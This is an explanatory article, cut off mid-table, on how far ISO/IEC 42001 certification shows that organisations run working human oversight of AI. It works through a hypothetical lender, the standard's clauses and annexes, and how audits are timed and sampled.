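# ISO/IEC 42001 certification as evidence of human oversight of AI in practice

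## What certification is and what it would have to show about oversight

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation governs its artificial intelligence. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in December 2023. A company can hire an outside firm to audit it against the standard, and receives a certificate if it passes. Several leading AI developers hold one. A certificate may or may not show that people watch over the company's AI and can step in when it goes wrong, although a customer or regulator may well assume it does. The answer depends on what certification examines and on what exactly counts as watching over the AI.

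### Standards for organisations and standards for products

A joint subcommittee on AI of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) drafted ISO/IEC 42001. According to *IEC*, a reference page from the engineers' association IEEE, the IEC dates to 1906 and is the main international body for electrical and electronic standards. Both ISO and the IEC work through technical committees in which national standards bodies take part. Their standards are not law in themselves, though a contract or a statute can call for them.

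ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so the common phrase "certified by ISO" is inaccurate. ISO also forbids the use of its logo in connection with certification. ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body, called a certification body, that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. Accreditation is an independent body's formal recognition that a certification body operates according to international standards.

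ISO's *Conformity assessment* lists products, services, processes, claims, systems and persons as things that an assessor can compare with requirements, and the assessments differ greatly in what they reveal. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns a management system, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, defines as the interacting elements of an organisation that establish its policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. An AI management system (AIMS) is one for developing, providing or using AI.

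An engineer tests a brake itself by mounting it on a rig, applying a fixed force and comparing the stopping distance with a limit. An auditor who certifies how a brake factory is run checks whether the managers have worked out what customers and the law require of a brake, whether staff have the resources to make it, whether anyone measures the finished parts, and what happens after a complaint. These practices don't guarantee a good brake, and a workshop with no paperwork can still make one.

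ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), then the world association of accreditation bodies, make the same distinction. Their *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* says customers should expect a firm with a certified quality management system to consistently supply products that meet customer and legal requirements. Customers should not conclude that every item will conform, that the product is better than a rival's, or that anyone has certified the product. Their companion statement on food safety, *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, says a certified food company may still have to recall its food.

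These statements promise confidence in results as well as in paperwork. But they describe what certification is for and are not evidence that certified firms do better. They also come from bodies with an interest in showing that certified firms do better.

ISO/IEC 42001 is one of many management system standards (MSS). ISO's *What's the difference between A 'Type A' and 'Type B' MSS?* lists standards on subjects from quality and information security to adventure tourism and sustainable cocoa. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, so organisations can be certified against it, as they can against the older ISO 9001 on quality and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Some other management system standards only give guidance and can't be used for certification. ISO 9001 is the most widely used quality standard in the world, according to Global ACI, which has taken over the International Accreditation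 Forum's role. The newest edition of ISO 9001 was published on 16 September 2026, and certified firms have three years to move to it from the 2015 edition.

All three standards follow what ISO calls the harmonized structure, with identical clause numbers and titles, much identical text, and shared core definitions. Each covers an organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. ISO/IEC 42001 adds requirements specific to AI, such as assessing an AI system's impact on individuals and societies. The shared structure lets companies run one system for several standards. It also helps in judging the AI certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 is young and the other two standards have a long record. How much customers have learned about quality or security from certification to the older standards is evidence of how much to expect from the new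 one.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with the European Union's AI Act and concluded that the standard governs an organisation's processes, whereas the Act governs AI systems and the roles of those who sell or deploy them. On that reading, the certificate is still relevant to human oversight, which is not a property of the model but depends on staffing, training, authority and time, all of which a management system arranges. A direct test of oversight would check whether a person faced with a wrong output actually catches it.

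### What a person has to be able to do

Human oversight here means people's ability, in practice, to understand an AI system, monitor it, interpret its outputs, correct or override them, and stop it. Appointing an "AI oversight officer" is not enough to establish oversight, which depends on what the officer can do in day-to-day work.

Suppose a lender uses an AI model to score every personal loan application and propose accepting or refusing it. Acceptances go out automatically. Each proposed refusal goes to a credit officer, who sees the application, the score and the model's main reasons, and can confirm or reverse the refusal. As Dhiman notes, the AI Act classifies creditworthiness assessment as a high-risk use, for which Article 14 requires human oversight.

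For the credit officer, understanding the system means knowing, for example, that the model was trained mostly on people with salaries and does badly with the self-employed. Monitoring means that someone would notice if refusals in one postcode doubled in a week. Interpreting a score means knowing what it measures, such as knowing that a score of 62 does not mean a 62% chance of default. The officer can override the model only if reversals take effect and officers are not penalised for reversing many refusals. Stopping the model requires someone on duty with the authority and technical means to switch it off and send applications to people instead.

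An organization can document each of these abilities even if its staff lack them in practice. For example, an officer with full authority to reverse a refusal but only forty seconds per file cannot meaningfully override decisions.

### Four claims that one certificate might support

Suppose the lender gets an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and puts it on its website. A refused applicant reads that the lender's AI governance is certified and concludes that a person checked the decision properly. That conclusion combines four claims that need different evidence.

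The most modest claim is that an oversight procedure exists. The lender has a document that says a credit officer reviews every proposed refusal within two working days and may reverse it. Reading the document is enough to verify this claim.

Next, staff have to carry out the procedure. The document doesn't show that they do, because the lender could have written it in March and ignored it since. In a busy month, a team leader might confirm three hundred refusals in one click to clear the queue. ISO/IEC uses the term "documented information" for both the documents an organisation creates in order to operate and the records that give evidence of results, but only the records help show whether staff followed the procedure. Even records are limited evidence, because someone can log "reviewed, confirmed" in one second without opening the file.

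A procedure that staff follow faithfully may still not work. If every officer opens every file, spends ten minutes on it and agrees with the model even when it is wrong, the lender has a written procedure and a complete, accurate log but no working oversight. To find this out, someone would have to slip a hundred refusals known to be mistaken into the queue and count how many the officers reverse. The review works if they reverse ninety, but if they reverse only five, it does little except delay the applicant by two days.

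The remaining claim is that all this covers the system in question. Suppose the lender also makes car loans and scores them with a different model, bought from a supplier, with no human review. Under ISO/IEC's rules, an organisation sets the boundaries of its own AI management system, and the "organisation" can be one part of a larger company. The lender may therefore properly certify only its personal-loan business. Someone refused a car loan would then be wrong to rely on the certificate, however careful the auditor had been.

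These claims are not strictly cumulative. Oversight can work without a written procedure. For example, a small lender with two experienced officers who know the model's weak spots might catch nearly every bad refusal and have nothing to show an auditor. It would fail the audit even though it does what the applicant cares about. Coverage is a separate question for each of the other claims.

Under the rules for certification bodies, certification is meant to establish more than the first of the four. According to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of management systems* (2015), it is meant to demonstrate that a management system conforms to the requirements, can consistently achieve the organisation's stated policy and objectives, and is effectively implemented. An organisation that has written procedures but does not use them should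 fail on the last count. A defender of the certificate can fairly say that it is supposed to cover what staff do as well as what the manual contains.

The words "stated policy and objectives" create a difficulty because the organisation sets its own AI objectives. ISO/IEC defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation does what it planned and achieves the results it planned. If the lender's objective is to review every refusal within two working days, officers can meet it by agreeing with every refusal on time. If the objective is for officers to reverse at least eight in ten mistaken refusals, an auditor can check something that bears on whether the review works. The lender could hold the same certificate with either objective. ISO/IEC warns of this problem in a note to its definition of a control (a measure an organisation adopts to keep a risk in check): "Controls may not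 always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect."

### How far a pass should move a belief

A certificate is evidence of oversight if firms with working oversight get certified even slightly more often than firms without it. Because that bar is so low, the strength of the evidence matters more. It depends on how often firms *without* working oversight also pass, which is easy to overlook.

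Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 lenders apply for certification and half of them have working oversight. If 95% of the lenders with working oversight pass the audit, and 80% of those without it also pass, then 475 lenders with working oversight and 400 without it are certified. About 54% of certified lenders therefore have working oversight. Someone who gave a lender a 50% chance of having working oversight before the audit should raise that estimate to about 54% after learning that it passed.

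The general rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

odds after the pass = odds before the pass × (pass rate with working oversight ÷ pass rate without it)

Here the ratio in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19. A ratio of 1 would mean that the certificate carried no information at all. The high pass rate among good lenders, which sounds reassuring, does very little work. Holding it at 95% and changing only the pass rate among lenders without working oversight gives quite different answers:

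| Pass rate without working oversight | Chance of working oversight after a pass, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 54% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |

The ratio also depends on the claim. An auditor who asks to see the oversight procedure will rarely pass a lender that has none, so the bottom row may be about right for the claim that a procedure exists. The top row is more plausible for the claim that the procedure works. A lender whose officers agree with every refusal still has a document to show, a full log and staff who can describe their duties, so to an auditor it may look almost exactly like a lender whose officers catch mistakes. Even a sound audit can therefore yield a certificate that is strong evidence that a procedure exists but weak evidence that it works.

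Failing an audit would be more informative than passing one. With the original numbers, 25 lenders with working oversight and 100 without it fail, so a lender known to have failed has only a 20% chance of having working oversight. Outsiders can seldom use this, because a lender without a certificate may have failed an audit or may never have asked for one.

Repeated audits add little evidence. Certified firms face shorter follow-up audits, normally every year, and three passes in a row would raise the 50% to about 63% if the audits were independent and had the same pass rates. They are unlikely to be independent, because if the first auditor could not tell careful review from automatic agreement by reading the log, another auditor reading next year's log probably could not either.

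The calculation leaves out two ways a certificate could be stronger evidence than the audit alone. Firms that apply may be more careful than others, in which case the starting figure for applicants should be above 50%. It could also be below 50% if firms with something to hide are the most eager to be certified. Preparing for the audit may also change a firm. A lender that has to write down who reviews refusals may discover that nobody does, and appoint someone. Either effect could make working oversight common among certified lenders even if the audit barely distinguishes good review from bad. Testing this would require comparing firms' performance before and after certification, and with that of similar firms that never applied.

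## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires on human oversight

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require anyone to oversee an AI system. The words "human oversight" appear only in the guidance on carrying out the 38 controls in the standard's first annex, not in the controls themselves or in the clauses that an organisation must meet to gain a certificate. If an organisation chooses to commit itself to human oversight, it must carry out that commitment and check the results. What a certificate implies about oversight therefore depends heavily on what the organisation committed to.

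The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) is an identical adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 and contains its full text. A European edition of May 2026 still uses ISO/IEC's 2023 wording. In ISO's drafting, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility.

### What every certified organisation must do

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which share their structure with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001. An organisation can't leave any of them out. It first works out its role (for example, as a developer, supplier or user of AI) and the scope of its management system (clause 4). Top management issues an AI policy and assigns responsibilities (clause 5). The clauses most relevant to oversight run from planning (clause 6) to improvement (clause 10).

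The requirement on competence (7.2) comes closest to human oversight. An organisation must determine what competence people need if their work affects its AI performance, make sure they have it, and keep evidence that they do. The lender whose credit officers review proposed refusals would have to do this for those officers, but the clause does not require it to have such officers.

Risk assessment matters more because it determines which controls an organisation needs. The organisation first sets its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones (6.1.1). ISO/IEC adds in a note that the organisation decides which view of risk suits its context. Clause 6.1.2 then requires an assessment process that gives consistent and comparable results when repeated. The organisation identifies the risks that bear on its AI objectives and assesses their consequences for itself, individuals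 and societies. It estimates how likely the risks are where it can, compares them with its criteria and ranks them for treatment.

Suppose the lender finds that its model wrongly refuses many self-employed applicants. It can't ignore the harm to them, because the assessment has to cover consequences for individuals. But the lender decides how much of that harm is acceptable. Clause 6.1.1 doesn't rule out a limit of one wrongful refusal in a hundred, or one in ten. As Dhiman points out, the definition of high or unacceptable risk has to come from context, contract or law.

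The organisation next chooses how to treat each risk (6.1.3). It determines all the controls it needs and compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any necessary ones. It must also consider the guidance in Annex B, write a statement of applicability listing its controls, and draw up a treatment plan. Designated managers have to approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The lender can therefore keep a considerable risk of wrongful refusals, provided a designated manager accepts it on record.

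The AI system impact assessment (6.1.4) concentrates on people outside the organisation. The organisation must determine how deploying the system, using it as intended and misusing it in foreseeable ways could affect individuals, groups and societies. It must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. Annex B suggests asking whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, and mentions access to loans as a societal impact, so the lender could not easily claim that its model is harmless. Annex B also suggests that a significant change in the level of automation, such as the lender no longer reviewing refusals, can be a reason for a new assessment. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), a companion standard, gives further guidance. However, an organisation that finds serious consequences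 doesn't have to respond with human oversight or any other particular measure.

The requirements become firmer once an organisation has decided that a control is necessary. Under clause 8.1 it must implement the control, monitor whether it is effective, and consider corrective action if it doesn't achieve the intended result. Under clause 8.3 it must verify that its treatment plan works and review any treatment that doesn't. These duties address ISO/IEC's own warning that controls may not have their intended effect. If the lender lists human review of refusals as a necessary control, it must put the review into practice and monitor whether it works, as well as write the procedure.

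The organisation must also audit itself at planned intervals (9.2). The internal auditors, who can be employees or outsiders, check whether the management system meets both the standard and the organisation's own requirements, and whether the organisation has implemented it effectively. Internal rules therefore become audit criteria. If the lender's procedure requires officers to open every file, an officer who skips files is breaching a requirement, even though the standard doesn't mention loan files.

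Clause 10.2 covers such breaches, which ISO/IEC calls nonconformities. If an internal audit finds that a team leader confirmed three hundred refusals in one click, the lender must correct this, perhaps by reopening the files, and deal with the consequences, perhaps by writing to the applicants. It must also look for the cause and for similar cases, take any action needed to prevent a repeat, check that the action worked, and keep records. If the procedure had allowed bulk confirmation, there would be no nonconformity to correct.

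### The controls in Annex A and the guidance in Annex B

Annex A is a reference list of 38 controls, by Dhiman's count. It has nine headings and ten objectives (Dhiman says nine), because the heading on the AI life cycle has two. The other headings cover AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, data, information for interested parties, use of AI systems, and relations with suppliers and customers. Most controls are one-sentence instructions to define or document something. For example, control A.9.3 is to "identify and document objectives" for the responsible use of AI systems.

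Each control in Annex A is worded with "shall", but the annex's opening text allows organisations to leave controls out and design their own. Annex B repeats nearly all the controls with "should" in place of "shall", and adds guidance on how to carry them out. An organisation can extend, change or replace this guidance, and does not have to explain in its statement of applicability why it left any of it out. Annex B is labelled "normative", which normally marks binding text, but in practice organisations are only required to consider it, under clause 6.1.3.

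All seven passages on human oversight are in Annex B. None is a requirement, and each belongs to a control that an organisation can exclude.

| Guidance | Control it belongs to | What it suggests about oversight | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| B.3.2 | Define AI roles and responsibilities | Oversight is one of twelve areas that may need an assigned role | Example |
| B.4.6 | Document staff and their competences | The necessary staff may include people in oversight roles | Example |
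| B.5.3 | Document impact assessments | Record what oversight abilities, processes and tools exist to avoid harm | Item to consider |
| B.6.1.3 | Define development processes | Consider oversight requirements, especially if the system can affect people | Recommendation |
| B.8.2 | Give users the information they need | Tell users how and when to override the system, and what oversight it needs | Example |
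| B.9.3 | Set objectives for responsible use | Decide at which stages to include meaningful oversight, and train the people who do it | Recommendation, with examples |
| B.9.4 | Use the system as intended | Provide the resources for any oversight the system needs | Possible need |

NIST, the US government's standards institute, matched its AI risk framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and found much the same. It matched three items on human oversight almost entirely to passages in Annex B. The only numbered clause it listed for any of them was 7.2, on competence. NIST cites Annex B for controls throughout, so its table is better evidence of where these passages appear than of their status. Dhiman's comparison, by contrast, matches the AI Act's article on human oversight to "Annex A oversight controls". No control in Annex A mentions oversight, so a reader of that table could conclude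 that the standard is stricter than it is.

B.9.3 is the fullest passage on human oversight. It suggests having people check the AI system's outputs and giving them authority to override its decisions. It also suggests monitoring accuracy, reporting concerns about outputs or changes in performance, and considering whether automated decisions are appropriate. If the system's instructions call for human oversight, the organisation should make sure it happens. Overseers should know the instructions and their duties, and be trained in both.

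As advice, this is quite good. Together with nearby passages, it covers everything human oversight has to include. Training helps people understand the system, and B.9.3 includes both monitoring and the authority to override. Under B.6.2.4, an organisation can evaluate whether people who make decisions from the outputs can interpret them adequately. B.6.2.7 suggests documenting a plan for failures, which can include turning features off. A lender that followed all of this advice would probably have decent oversight.

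The guidance includes no test of the people who oversee the AI. It doesn't cover how long a reviewer needs per case, how many cases one person can handle, or what share of wrong outputs reviewers should catch. The closest passage, B.6.2.6 in Annex B, is about testing the AI system, and under it assessing performance can require deliberately introducing erroneous data. Adding mistaken refusals to the credit officers' queue would be a similar test of the reviewers.

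### How an organisation leaves a control out

An organisation lists the controls it considers necessary in a statement of applicability, with reasons for including or excluding controls. ISO/IEC notes in its definition of the statement that organisations may not need every control in Annex A and may add controls of their own. The statement must reflect all the risks the organisation has identified.

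An organisation can exclude a control because, for example, it did not find the control necessary in its risk assessment or external rules such as laws do not require it (Clause 6.1.3). The exclusion can be general or apply only to particular AI systems. A lender that trains no models might reasonably exclude the control on preparing data. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no test of how good a reason must be, although an auditor could challenge one that contradicts the organisation's risk assessment.

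An organisation can leave out human oversight without even this much explanation, because oversight isn't a listed control that it would have to mark as excluded. It can include A.9.3, choose fairness and reliability as its objectives for responsible use, and not follow the guidance on oversight. Under the opening of Annex B, it doesn't have to justify that choice in the statement of applicability.

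An organisation can also leave oversight to somebody else. Control A.10.2 is about dividing responsibilities among suppliers, partners and customers. In Oracle's account of its own AI management system, Oracle is responsible for verifying that the underlying models meet standards of fairness and robustness, while its customers are responsible for whether human oversight applies to sensitive decisions. This division is sensible because Oracle can't staff a customer's review desk. But a lender that bought an AI product on these terms would have to provide the oversight itself, whether or not it or its supplier was certified.

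Anyone relying on a certificate therefore needs the statement of applicability too. For example, the *SAP SE ISO 42001 Certificate* (2025), which the Canadian certification body MSECB issued to the German software company SAP, defines its scope by reference to version 1.5 of SAP's statement. SAP has a public page for the statement, which compares its controls with Annex A. The standard does not require this openness, since an organisation has to make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate".

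### Two lenders with the same certificate

Suppose two lenders use the same model for personal loans and both send proposed refusals to credit officers. One wants its officers to catch the model's mistakes. The other wants to be able to say that a person was involved. With invented details, the relevant parts of their statements of applicability and supporting documents might look like this:

| Entry | Lender with strong review | Lender with nominal review |
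|---|---|---|
| Risk | The model refuses people who would repay | The model refuses people who would repay |
| Risk criterion (6.1.1) | At most 1 in 100 final refusals is wrong | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants complain |
| Objective for responsible use (A.9.3) | Officers reverse at least 80% of mistaken refusals | Officers review 99% of refusals within two working days |
| Human resources (A.4.6) | Included: trained credit officers, enough for ten minutes per file | Included: officers with a one-hour course |
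| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Included: score, decision, reasons and time spent | Included: score, decision and date |
| Reports of harm from outsiders (A.8.3) | Included: applicants can ask a second officer to look again | Excluded: the general complaints line is enough |
| Lender's own control | Officer examines the file and may reverse the refusal | Officer confirms or reverses the refusal |
| Check on effectiveness (8.1) | Share of planted mistakes that officers reverse | Share of reviews finished on time |

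Both lenders have identified the risk, set criteria and objectives, chosen controls, justified the one exclusion and arranged to measure something. The lender with nominal review has also listed human review as a control of its own, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require.

If that lender's treatment plan relies on officers to reduce wrongful refusals, a careful auditor would still have good grounds for recording a nonconformity against the nominal version. Clause 8.3 requires the lender to verify that the plan is effective, and clause 9.1 requires it to choose methods that will ensure valid results. Counting punctual reviews doesn't verify that officers reduce wrongful refusals. The complaints criterion is also weak, because people who would have repaid a loan usually can't tell that the model misjudged them.

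The lender can answer this objection by rewriting its plan so that the review has a narrower purpose, which is to have a member of staff confirm every refusal promptly. The timeliness of reviews would then be a valid measure of whether the control works as intended. If management also accepted the remaining risk of wrongful refusals, the documents would be consistent again. Both lenders could therefore conform, although an applicant wrongly refused by the model would have a good chance of getting the decision reversed at one and almost none at the other.

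The lender with strong review may have the worse record. If its officers reverse 70% of the planted mistakes, it has missed its own target and must consider corrective action. The other lender reviews 99.5% of refusals on time and has nothing to correct. An organisation that cares mainly about a clean audit has a reason to set objectives it can easily meet.

A third lender could drop human review and instead treat the risk by retraining the model and running a complaints line. Its statement of applicability would not need to mention oversight. A legal duty of human oversight can close this gap, because an organisation's AI objectives must take applicable requirements into account. A lender under that duty couldn't credibly ignore it when planning. Without such a duty, any obligation to have human oversight comes only from the lender's own risk assessment.

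### Whether the standard should set a minimum

There is a serious case for leaving all this to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for organisations of any size that provide or use AI, and the roles it lists include AI developers, platform providers, testers, data suppliers and ordinary users. A rule that a person must review every unfavourable decision may make sense for a lender, but not for a company that sells training data or an email provider whose spam filter makes millions of decisions a day. Even among lenders, ten minutes per file might be too long for a small overdraft and too short for a mortgage. In its introduction, ISO/IEC 42001 defends a risk-based approach, in which the level of control fits the particular use, and mentions the need to balance governance against innovation.

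In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article for privacy professionals, Davies says a multinational could use the standard as a single framework for the whole group because it favours no jurisdiction's rules. Davies also thinks it suits organisations that are already developing their own approach, but calls it "light on detail" and warns that it won't help those looking for a ready-made template.

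*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) is harsher, arguing that an organisation can comply with ISO standards while deploying a system that is biased, unsafe or uncontrollable in a particular setting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly treats the certificate as evidence that an organisation has a documented and audited process for handling AI risks, not that any system is safe, legal or fair. The text of the standard supports this, as the two lenders show. The argument establishes what the standard permits, but not how often certified organisations take advantage of it.

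One response is to leave the standard as it is and assess the AI system separately. For AI that controls physical equipment, *CEDAR-42001* (2026) adds a diagnosis of the system alongside the unchanged conformity verdict, because ISO/IEC 42001 prescribes neither a system architecture nor security levels. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) similarly contrasts the standard with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which assessors use to examine an individual AI system step by step. On this view, the standard's lack of a minimum is a reason not to expect too much from the certificate and to rely on other checks for the rest.

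The need for flexibility explains why there is no uniform level of oversight, but not why oversight isn't a control at all. ISO/IEC set minimums elsewhere in Annex A. The control on operating an AI system (A.6.2.6) lists system and performance monitoring, repairs, updates and support as the minimum, and the control on event logs (A.6.2.8) calls for logging at least while the system is in use. An organisation can exclude these controls too, but it has to give a reason. The range of possible users isn't an obvious obstacle either, since *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, includes requirements for human oversight that aren't specific to any sector.

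ISO/IEC is also preparing a separate document, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025). Public comment on the draft closed in Germany in February 2026. More detailed advice may help organisations that want to do oversight well, but guidance in a separate document would not oblige ISO/IEC 42001 certificate holders to do any oversight.

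A modest change would be to add human oversight to Annex A as a thirty-ninth control. The data supplier and the email provider could still exclude it with a one-sentence justification. The lender without human review would have to record why nobody checks its refusals, and its auditor could question the reason. This would not guarantee that officers at the lender with nominal review catch mistakes, since that lender already lists human review. To address this, the control would also have to require a test of whether reviewers catch mistakes, at least for systems that affect people's legal position or life opportunities.

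## How the certification audit is carried out

The lender with strong review and the lender with nominal review could both conform to ISO/IEC 42001 on paper. An auditor might still tell them apart by visiting their offices, talking to the credit officers and opening files. Whether that happens depends on what auditors must examine, how long they have and what they accept as evidence.

The audit follows two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the certification of any management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI, and ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to the older standard. Most of their text appears in *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that NABCB, India's accreditation body, uses to examine certification bodies. *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021),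 from the Philippines, has fuller wording on the two stages of the audit.

These checklists show what auditors are supposed to do, but most public accounts of actual audits come from firms that sell them and have an interest in making them sound thorough and manageable.

### Agreeing what to audit

The lender first applies to a certification body, describing the scope it wants, its sites and staff, any outsourced processes, and any consultants who helped it prepare. The certification body then checks that it is competent to do the audit. Under ISO/IEC 42006, it must also make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the lender relies on something partly outside the scope, such as a supplier's computers, its risk assessment must cover the connection.

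In *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026), two auditors at the American firm Schellman say that a client ends up certifying a very explicit scope, which names the AI systems it covers. The rule on significant processes should stop the lender from certifying its loan-scoring model without the desk that reviews refusals, but it probably doesn't stop the lender from leaving out car loans, which use a different model.

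It is hard to check that a company's list of AI systems is complete. Before ISO/IEC 42001 came out, the Standards Council of Canada, the country's accreditation body, ran a trial in which the accounting firm EY assessed ATB Financial, a financial institution in Alberta, against a draft of the standard. According to the council's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024), the most significant challenge for both firms was determining whether ATB knew about all its AI models. Models could be in teams that don't traditionally build them, in open-source applications, in suppliers' products or in ordinary business software. A company is unlikely to have assigned anyone to oversee a system it doesn't know it has, and an auditor who picks systems from the company's list won't pick that one.

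The certification body must also ask, before the audit, whether the client will withhold any records as confidential. ISO/IEC 42006 lists source code, raw data, and records on the design and effectiveness of controls as examples. The certification body decides whether it can do an adequate audit without the withheld material. If it can't, the audit can't take place until the client grants access. Suppose the lender offers its log of reviews but not the applicants' files, which contain personal data. Auditors who accepted this could see that an officer had confirmed a refusal, but not whether confirming it was reasonable.

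### How long the auditors have

ISO/IEC 42006 sets out audit time in an annex that certification bodies have to follow, as ISO (2025) indicates by labelling it normative. In the final draft, ISO (2025) based the calculation on the number of people involved in the AI life cycle, with factors for adjusting the result. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, from a firm that sells these audits, gives a table of auditor days that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. Some of its rows are:

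| People involved with AI | User, developer or provider of AI | Producer of AI | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 26–45 | 6 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 86–125 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |

An auditor day is one auditor's working day, so two auditors working for three days use six auditor days. Sensiba converts part-time work on AI into full-time equivalents. If the lender's officers review 10,000 proposed refusals a year at ten minutes each, they spend about 1,670 hours, or roughly one full-time job. With six more people managing the model and its risks, the lender has a headcount of seven and gets an audit of 3.5 days.

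At eight hours a day, the auditors have 28 hours to cover clauses 4 to 10 and the 38 controls in Annex A. Under ISO/IEC 42006, that total also includes time for report writing and team discussion. Even if the auditors spent all 28 hours on the controls, each control would get about 44 minutes.

The starting figure for audit time depends on how many people work with the AI, not on how many decisions it makes. If the lender cut its reviews from ten minutes to forty seconds per file, the same staff could process fifteen times as many refusals, and the table would still give 3.5 days. A certification body could add time through the adjustment factors.

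Schellman's published figures are in the same range. *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025), by one of its managers, puts stage 1 at one or two days and stage 2 at three to nine days or more. Schellman's *ISO 42001* (2025), an article written jointly with a consultancy, gives one to three weeks for stage 2. The estimates may differ because each author had clients of a different size in mind.

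### What the auditors must know

Under ISO/IEC 42006, each auditor needs education equivalent to a university degree and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, plus at least one year of work related to AI systems. An auditor also needs 24 hours of relevant training and must have completed at least ten audit days or three audits of management systems under supervision in the past five years.

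These minimums are stricter in form than those for information security. *Transition to ISO/IEC 27006-1:2024*, a bulletin from UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, notes that the newest rules for ISO/IEC 27001 auditors dropped a similar four-year requirement. However, few people have audited AI management systems for long. A team leader normally needs experience from at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but three information security audits are accepted instead until the end of 2027.

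The team as a whole must know all the controls in Annex A, relevant techniques such as machine learning, risk and impact assessment, and good practice on trustworthy AI in the client's industry. It must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. For the lender, that could mean tracing a cluster of wrongful refusals to an untrained officer.

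None of the listed subjects expressly covers how well people catch a machine's mistakes. An auditor with a year's experience in AI may know how to evaluate a credit model but not know what share of its wrong refusals a competent reviewer should notice.

### Stage 1: documents and design

The audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors review the documents, discuss the client's readiness with its staff, confirm the scope, and check that the client is planning and carrying out internal audits and management reviews. *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a note for clients by the British certification body LRQA, says the stage 1 visit usually lasts two days. LRQA's auditors examine the statement of applicability and the plans for treating risks and measuring results.

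In Stage 1, the auditor should learn whether the lender has a review procedure, who is responsible for it and what it is meant to achieve. This is also a good time to question a weak design. Under ISO/IEC 42006, one objective of the audit is to ensure that the client has identified the controls it needs based on its risk assessment. At the lender with nominal review, an auditor could ask how finishing reviews on time reduces wrongful refusals. The lender might then improve the review, or just narrow its stated purpose.

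At stage 1 the auditors report anything that could become a nonconformity, and the client has time to deal with it before stage 2. Tamura says the gap between the stages is typically four to twelve weeks and should not exceed six months. A lender whose officers had never logged their reviews could have them start logging after stage 1 and have two months of records by stage 2.

If the officers keep it up, this is a real benefit of certification. To try to measure such an effect, the Canadian trial had ATB complete a government questionnaire on the impact of algorithms, once before the assessment and once after. The Standards Council of Canada reports a "potential link" with a better ability to identify and reduce risks. With one company and no comparison group, the trial could hardly show more. The records also cover only two months, just after the company learned what the auditors will ask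 for, so they are a poor guide to what it does in an ordinary year.

### Stage 2: evidence of what people do

In stage 2, auditors evaluate whether the client has put the management system into practice and whether it is effective. This stage normally takes place at the client's sites, though auditors may do some of the work remotely if they first analyse the risks of doing so. They look at operational control, performance against objectives, internal audits and management's part in the system. ISO/IEC 42006 adds that they should confirm the client follows its own policies and procedures, which for the lender include the review of refusals.

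ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists three ways to gather evidence: interviews, observation of processes and activities, and review of documents and records. A guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says that when a company uses AI to make decisions about people, auditors will first ask for its review procedures, escalation paths and records of overrides.

If override records show that officers reversed 4 of 10,000 proposed refusals, an auditor should ask why. The model might be excellent, or the officers might not be reading the files. If one officer reverses 6% of refusals and another, with similar files, reverses none, at least one of them is probably doing the job badly.

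Auditors largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to check this. In the Canadian trial, EY had to translate the draft's requirements into specific activities and documents before it could assess ATB. The Standards Council of Canada concluded that certification bodies may need to go beyond the guidance in Annex B and specify the evidence for each control themselves. The Council's *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) adds that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" and that in higher-risk uses it should be paired with schemes that supply testable criteria and sampling rules, as in food safety. The Council accredits certification bodies for this standard and has good reason to promote it, so its view that the standard needs such additions carries some weight.

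### What a sample of records can find

Auditors can't read every file. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to gather information by "appropriate sampling" but doesn't set a sample size. Suppose the lender's procedure required a person to review 10,000 proposed refusals last year, and officers skipped 500 (5%) of them, leaving no entries in the log for those reviews. An auditor picks 25 refusals at random and looks for the record of each review.

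The chance that any one of them had its review is 95%. The chance that all 25 did is 0.95 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 28%, so the auditor has a 72% chance of finding at least one skipped review. If officers skipped only 1%, the chance falls to 22%. Larger samples do better:

| Refusals sampled | Chance of finding a skipped review if 5% were skipped | If 1% were skipped |
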